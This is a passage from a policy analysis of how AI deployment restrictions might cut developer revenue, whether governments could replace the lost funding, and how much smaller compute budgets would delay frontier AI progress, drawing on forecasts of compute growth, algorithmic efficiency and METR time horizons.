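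The argument is stronger for chips and people. If commercial demand fell, cloud companies would have spare data centers to rent, and researchers would have fewer well-paid jobs. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing power under one organization would give it four or five times as much as the largest existing project, and would bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year even without other help. They calculated in July 2025 that a national project with an Apollo-sized budget could, by the end of 2027, carry out a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. It would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

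The US government has started nothing on that scale, so the 2027 date is outdated. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and they noted that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply and that each jump in size requires months of preliminary experiments. But pooling existing chips doesn't require a large budget, and it would work better after a restriction had left some data centers idle.

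### Why a government might not step in

A legislature that had just restricted AI sales, perhaps because voters feared for their jobs, would have to explain why it was paying billions to develop more capable models. Governments sometimes restrict private sales of a technology and develop it themselves, as they did with nuclear weapons. But armies want AI for weapons, codebreaking and drone control, and existing models can do much of that.

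The Manhattan and Apollo programs also had a customer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government itself wanted the bomb and the moon landing, so neither program had to find a market. It contrasts them with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which was meant to produce technology for private buyers. One result was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, created to support large projects that industry would not fund. It closed in 1986, after oil prices fell. A government that took over general-purpose AI after closing much of its market could be in a similar position unless the military wanted the models.

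Government budgets are also slow. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a defense newsletter, reported in November that the US government was running on a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December, and that one analyst expected the regular defense budget to slip into early 2027. The administration wants $1.5 trillion for defense, but the Democrat likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee wants to cap it at $1 trillion. A new AI program would have to compete for that money with drones, missile defense and munitions.

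Congress can move faster when it wants to. The tax and spending law it passed in July 2025 gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion outside the normal budget, and the Pentagon had committed 97.5 percent of it by the end of September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*. In February 1944, leaders in Congress effectively gave the Manhattan Project a blank check while knowing almost nothing about it. The project cost $2.2 billion, up from its planners' first estimate of $148 million. Fear of an enemy made that possible, and a fall in an AI company's sales would not have the same effect unless China seemed about to overtake the United States.

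A state project might also train fewer models, since one organization would replace several that now duplicate each other's experiments. That might reassure people who worry about the number of dangerous models, but not those who worry about the most capable one, because the single project could have far more compute than any company has now. Secrecy would also make a later halt harder. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a country that refuses foreign inspectors access to its military data centers may also refuse them access to classified AI research, and that its rivals would need proof that it had no such program. The best evidence might be where researchers go, since few can advance the frontier and it would be noticeable if they disappeared into a secret program.

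### The American position in late 2026

President Trump does not want to restrict AI sales or take over the developers. On 28 September he told TIME that he would not nationalize the leading labs (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he said, "I might." He has also said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, citing competition with China (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He thinks regulation could put AI companies out of business and that criminal investigators can deal with abuses (Anews, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026).

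President Trump would probably veto a federal deployment restriction, and he signed an order in December 2025 to curb state regulation of AI. If a state such as California passed a strict limit on agents, his administration would be more likely to challenge the law in court than to pay the companies for their lost sales. A federal rescue is more plausible under a later president who accepted restrictions but did not want American developers to collapse.

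Trump's interest in stakes seems to be mainly financial. He told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. In early December he was considering one in Nvidia, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that the company did not need government help (Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026)). Trump might well buy into an AI developer if a state law had lowered its share price. But buying shares from existing shareholders would bring the company no money. Democrats will also control both chambers of Congress from January, and Cato analyst Tad DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes the government already has.

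### Chinese developers

Chinese developers depend less on AI sales than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and more on parent companies and outside investors. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, funded mostly by its shopping and cloud businesses. ByteDance has advertising income.

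The independent companies are more exposed. Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, seven times its revenue, and investors, including the city funds, covered the difference. MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent about $180 million on research. Both raised more than $500 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They could continue their research without sales if shareholders and local governments kept funding them.

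An American restriction would cost these companies little directly. MiniMax makes most of its money abroad, so it could lose some American subscribers, but Zhipu sells mainly in China. American customers who switched to Chinese open-weight models would pay the developers little. Chinese developers would probably benefit less from cheaper chips than other foreign developers, because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. They would also have fewer American models to distill.

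A restriction would narrow the American lead over China without closing it at once. China spends about 0.4 percent of its output on data centers, according to Roeloffs in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*. That is roughly $80 billion a year, and American investment would still be four times as large even if a restriction halved it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the two countries together control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, so no third country could quickly take the lead. A shrinking lead is more likely than anything else to persuade Congress to pay.

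### How large a gap public money could fill

The strict limit on agents described earlier would remove 14 percent of sales, which at current rates is about $19 billion a year for Anthropic and OpenAI together. If OpenAI keeps 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving and selling its models, as Anthropic does, the two companies would lose about $13 billion a year that could have gone to research. That annual loss is more than the government's equity program has cost so far. Existing contracts and spare budgets probably couldn't cover it, but a single act of Congress could.

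Losing 45 percent of sales would cost the two companies about $41 billion a year after subtracting the same costs. The $152.4 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon in 2025 would cover that loss for almost four years. As a share of U.S. output, $41 billion a year is about a third of what the Manhattan Project took at its peak, so the economy could bear the expense and the obstacle would be political.

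Lost growth would be much more expensive to replace. If a rule held OpenAI's revenue at its current $70 billion a year, the company would fall at least $210 billion short of its plan for 2030, or about $139 billion after serving and selling costs. Replacing that for one company would cost more than the Manhattan Project did at its peak, when it took a share of output equal to $122 billion today. Guaranteeing the company's loans wouldn't be much cheaper, because a developer that had permanently lost its growth could hardly repay them, and the government would end up paying most of them itself.

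Public money could therefore replace losses of up to roughly $120 billion a year if the government were as determined as it was in 1944 or 1966. Without a war or a race with a clear rival, the limit is probably closer to $20 billion. Losses from a permanent, industry-wide restriction that stopped growth would exceed both figures within a few years. A ban on AI therapy would cause no losses that a government would need to replace.

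## How far smaller budgets would slow AI progress

If neither investors nor governments replaced the lost money, a developer would have less research compute than it had planned. Its models would still improve, but more slowly. The delay would depend mostly on whether its researchers could keep finding better algorithms with fewer chips.

### Compute and algorithms

A developer can build a better model by training with more compute or by getting more out of the same compute. Researchers multiply the two and call the result effective compute:

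**effective compute = compute used in training × algorithmic efficiency**

A method that reaches the same performance with half the chips doubles algorithmic efficiency. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold.

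The efficiency figure is the less certain one because it can't be taken directly from spending records. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold.

A smaller budget reduces the first factor directly and the second by leaving less compute for experiments, which use most research compute. Calero cautions that his estimate of 10 percent for the final run rests mainly on data from OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, including about $500 million on final runs.

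Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final runs at Zhipu and MiniMax, which disclosed their compute bills when they went public. The share was about 12 percent at Zhipu and 23 percent at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

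A developer that lost a fifth of its research compute could therefore keep its final run the same size and cut everything else by about 22 percent, which would reduce its search for better methods.

A company with a smaller budget might copy other people's methods instead of running as many experiments. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can learn what works from published papers, rumors and the leaders' own models. But Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu, which are well placed to copy, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. And if a restriction slowed every leading developer at once, there would be less to copy.

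### How much compute an advance needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute algorithmic advances have needed. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, that Meta and DeepSeek used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then added up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments that produced the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements needed hardly any computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some of these still needed many chips for a short test.

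Barnett then asked how many of the 36 advances researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. One cap limited total computation to the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, and a separate one limited hardware to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each would have blocked only about half of the advances. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

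At the prices Denain and Wu assume, renting eight H100s for a year costs between $105,000 and $210,000. No plausible deployment restriction would reduce OpenAI's or Anthropic's budget to anywhere near that, so on Barnett's evidence at least half of the advances would still happen despite any resulting cut in revenue.

The study probably understates how much compute the advances needed. Barnett counted only reported experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a method works in large models. He also left out methods that closed companies keep secret and everything after pre-training, where much recent progress has come from. Among advances that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical advance in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, still far fewer than developers used to train frontier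 models in 2025.

Barnett acknowledges a bias in the other direction, since researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need less compute.

A cap forbids any experiment above a certain size, while a smaller budget still allows experiments of any size but fewer of them. If researchers try 50 ideas for each one that works, a lab that can afford only 40 attempts finds fewer good ideas, even if every attempt is small.

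Some algorithmic advances also help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls these advances scale-dependent and offers evidence, partly extrapolated, that two of them could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. If this is right, algorithms seemed to improve every year partly because developers kept using them in bigger models. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress even if researchers had just as many ideas.

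Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that an improvement helps equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also makes this assumption and leaves testing it for future work. Calero thinks that training models to reason step by step would not have worked at GPT-2's scale, however much compute researchers had for experiments. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that practitioners see many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail at scale. He adds that nobody has publicly established how severely compute limits frontier research.

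### Time horizons when compute grows more slowly

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly.

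They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, so researchers need ever more compute to keep improving efficiency at a steady rate. As long as final runs and experiments grow in step, it follows that

**growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute**

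so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves as well. The constant comes from OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at each size. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope for both explained 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training data. The researchers do not consider this decisive because it rests on two families and the gains seem to level off slightly at the highest levels of compute.

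They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. They projected that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is larger for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the needed progress would come after spending growth slows. If extra compute also brings diminishing gains, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

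The result changes little when the model includes human researchers' contributions to algorithmic progress. In that version, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent.

These delays are not forecasts of what a law would do. OpenAI planned that slowdown with no deployment restriction in sight, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reason to expect a slowdown even without a law. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total has grown about threefold. Once developers use most of the world's supply, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. Any delay caused by a law would add to that slowdown, so comparing progress under the law with the old trend would overstate the law's effect.

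The trend has also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier figure of seven months, though OpenAI's compute grew no faster in 2025 than in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio between growth in time horizons and growth in compute. New training methods may explain the change, or AI may already be speeding up the research.

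### Whether AI researchers would need the chips

Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until AI can speed up its own development without more compute, if that ever happens. A developer with a smaller budget could then make up the loss with AI labor.

The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. The higher it is between research labor and compute, the more extra researchers can make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity for AI research with two models. In the baseline model, compute and labor are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with frontier models, the elasticity is about zero, so more AI labor would achieve little without more chips. The data behind both estimates are thin, especially on wages and research compute.

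*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more work on algorithms partly making up the difference. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial share of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so that threshold is probably close.

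A developer with a smaller budget has less compute both for running research agents and for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as separate inputs, and a shortage of either could hold back progress. Even a developer with half the chips would still benefit from better models in the two ways that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes. Each chip would do more research work, and agents would take over tasks that only people could do before.

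The case for deployment restrictions depends less than it first appears on the elasticity of substitution between AI labor and experiments. Even if AI labor replaces experiments easily, a developer with less money can afford less of that labor. The argument fails only if models improve so fast on a fixed stock of chips that the size of the stock hardly matters.

### Working out a delay

Suppose a restriction cuts the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. Without it, efficiency would have tripled each year, so effective compute would have grown 225-fold after two years. The time a developer needs to reach that level under the rule is

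**years needed = ln(required growth) ÷ ln(new yearly growth)**

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and the developer needs 2.7 years (5.42 ÷ 2.01), arriving about eight months late. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, efficiency improves only 1.9-fold a year and effective compute grows 4.7-fold. The developer then needs 3.5 years, arriving about 18 months late.

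| Growth of compute under the rule | Compute after two years, compared with no rule | Delay if efficiency still triples yearly | Delay if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 36% lower | 2 months | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | 75% lower | 8 months | 18 months |
| 1.3-fold a year | 93% lower | 2 years | 10 years |

The bottom row roughly shows what would happen if spending stopped growing, since chips deliver about 30 percent more computation per dollar each year. Its ten-year figure is far outside the range of data the model was fitted to, so it means little more than that progress would nearly stall.

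In the middle row, a developer has a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had after two years, a far larger loss than the restrictions examined earlier would probably cause. The strict limit on agents might cost 14 percent of revenue, which would reduce research by 3.5 to 21 percent, based on evidence from the drug industry. If that is a one-time loss and compute then grows fivefold a year as before, the developer recovers within a week to two months. A rule has to lower the growth rate year after year to cause long delays, and it could do that by closing the market that investors expected to grow.

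The delay also depends on what would have happened without the rule. If the chip supply would have limited growth to threefold a year anyway, a rule that lowers it to 2.5-fold delays the level otherwise expected after two years by about five months if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, and by about two months if it doesn't.

Smaller budgets would not slow progress as soon as a law passed, because Anthropic orders its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the first year, its researchers might gain chips freed by departing customers. If compute kept growing fivefold for the first 12 to 18 months and 2.5-fold after that, the 18-month delay in the table would shrink to four and a half to nine months, and the eight-month delay to two to four.

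If a restriction reached only some developers, the others would pull ahead, and how much that matters depends on the measure of progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget never grows with rivals whose budgets grow exponentially. The developer with the fixed budget still gets better chips and algorithms, like its rivals. It eventually catches up on any measure with a ceiling, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, but it may never catch up on an open-ended measure such as the time horizon.

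By one estimate, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, that takes 20 months. A developer with a frozen budget and access to the same algorithms needs about 40 months. If a capability becomes dangerous once a model can do it reliably, a frozen budget only postpones the danger. If the danger comes from having much stronger AI than anyone else, budgets still matter.

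### What happens when the rule ends

Progress lost during a slowdown can be made up later. While a rule holds a developer back, chips and algorithms keep improving, and investors may hold on to their money. When the rule ends, the developer can suddenly train a much larger model than its last one. People who study slowdowns call this potential for a sudden jump an overhang. Calero adds that a larger potential jump makes a big training run more profitable, which attracts still more money.

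Suppose the rule that cut growth to 2.5-fold lasted exactly two years. If algorithmic efficiency had kept tripling, the developer would be six months behind where it would otherwise have been. If investors then came back and it could rent the missing chips quickly, it would make up almost all of that delay, apart from the time needed to train its next model. If algorithmic progress had instead slowed in proportion, the developer would be ten months behind, and new chips would make up about six of those. The remaining four months would come from experiments it never ran, although it could recover some of that time by copying others.

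A deployment restriction should leave developers with less unused training capacity than a ban on large training runs would. A training ban may leave them with the money and chips for a bigger model they are forbidden to build, whereas a deployment restriction lets them train anything they have the resources for, so they use most of their money and chips as they go. But they might accumulate models they can't sell, which would bring in revenue as soon as the restriction was repealed.

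Supporters can reply that a lasting rule stops much of the overhang from forming. Calero makes this point about slowdowns in general. During a six-month pause, chips keep improving at their usual pace. Over five years, weaker demand would slow those improvements and leave fewer new chips. Data centers that were not built because of the rule would also take years to build after it ended. He cautions that all this depends on how the chip industry responds to lower demand, which is hard to predict.

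The AI Futures Project worries most about overhang at the end of a treaty, when countries might hold large stocks of chips that they had kept out of AI development. It proposed that the parties be able to destroy each other's compute, so that nobody could gain by breaking out of the treaty. It considers this less important for a slowdown in one country, which it expects to be short.

Short-term restrictions are therefore the most likely to achieve nothing. They are also the easiest to pass, and investors are most willing to wait them out.

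### When the delay would come

Calero distinguishes time gained early from time gained in what he calls a critical window, the range of capabilities just before AI becomes dangerous. Preparation does the most good in this window because researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. A pause that ends before AI enters the window adds no time inside it. If the rebound after the pause makes developers pass through the window faster than they otherwise would have, the pause makes things slightly worse.

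The AI Futures Project also values later delays more, partly because more capable AI can help with safety research and government. In its modeling, most of the delay from holding research to a constant small share of compute came while models were still fairly weak. Whitfill and colleagues instead find the longest delays at the most advanced capability levels.

The two disagree because they make different assumptions about automated research. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI speeds up its own development once it can do the work of software engineers, so the last stretch goes quickly even with little compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave out that feedback, and under their assumptions a developer short of chips falls further behind with every step. Which pattern would hold for a smaller budget depends on whether experiments remain the bottleneck when agents do the research. *Will Compute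 Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gave two answers to that question.

Timing is a problem for supporters who care mainly about the dangerous period. In the AI Futures Project's example, that period lasts only 18 months, and developers would have ordered most of the compute for it by the time it began. A rule passed at the start would cut their sales within weeks but would barely reduce their compute until the period was nearly over. It would not restrict their internal use of the new models at any point.

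To slow AI progress during that period by reducing funding, a legislature would have to restrict deployment a year or two before the period began and keep the restriction in force until it ended, probably without knowing either date in advance.

Delays at low capability levels are still somewhat useful. The AI Futures Project notes that they give companies longer to secure their models against theft and make it easier to slow down again later. Some of its members think aggressive slowing would already be good today, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. Someone who mainly wants time for a treaty, or for voters to notice what is happening, might welcome a four-month delay in 2028 even if all of it came before the dangerous stage of AI development.
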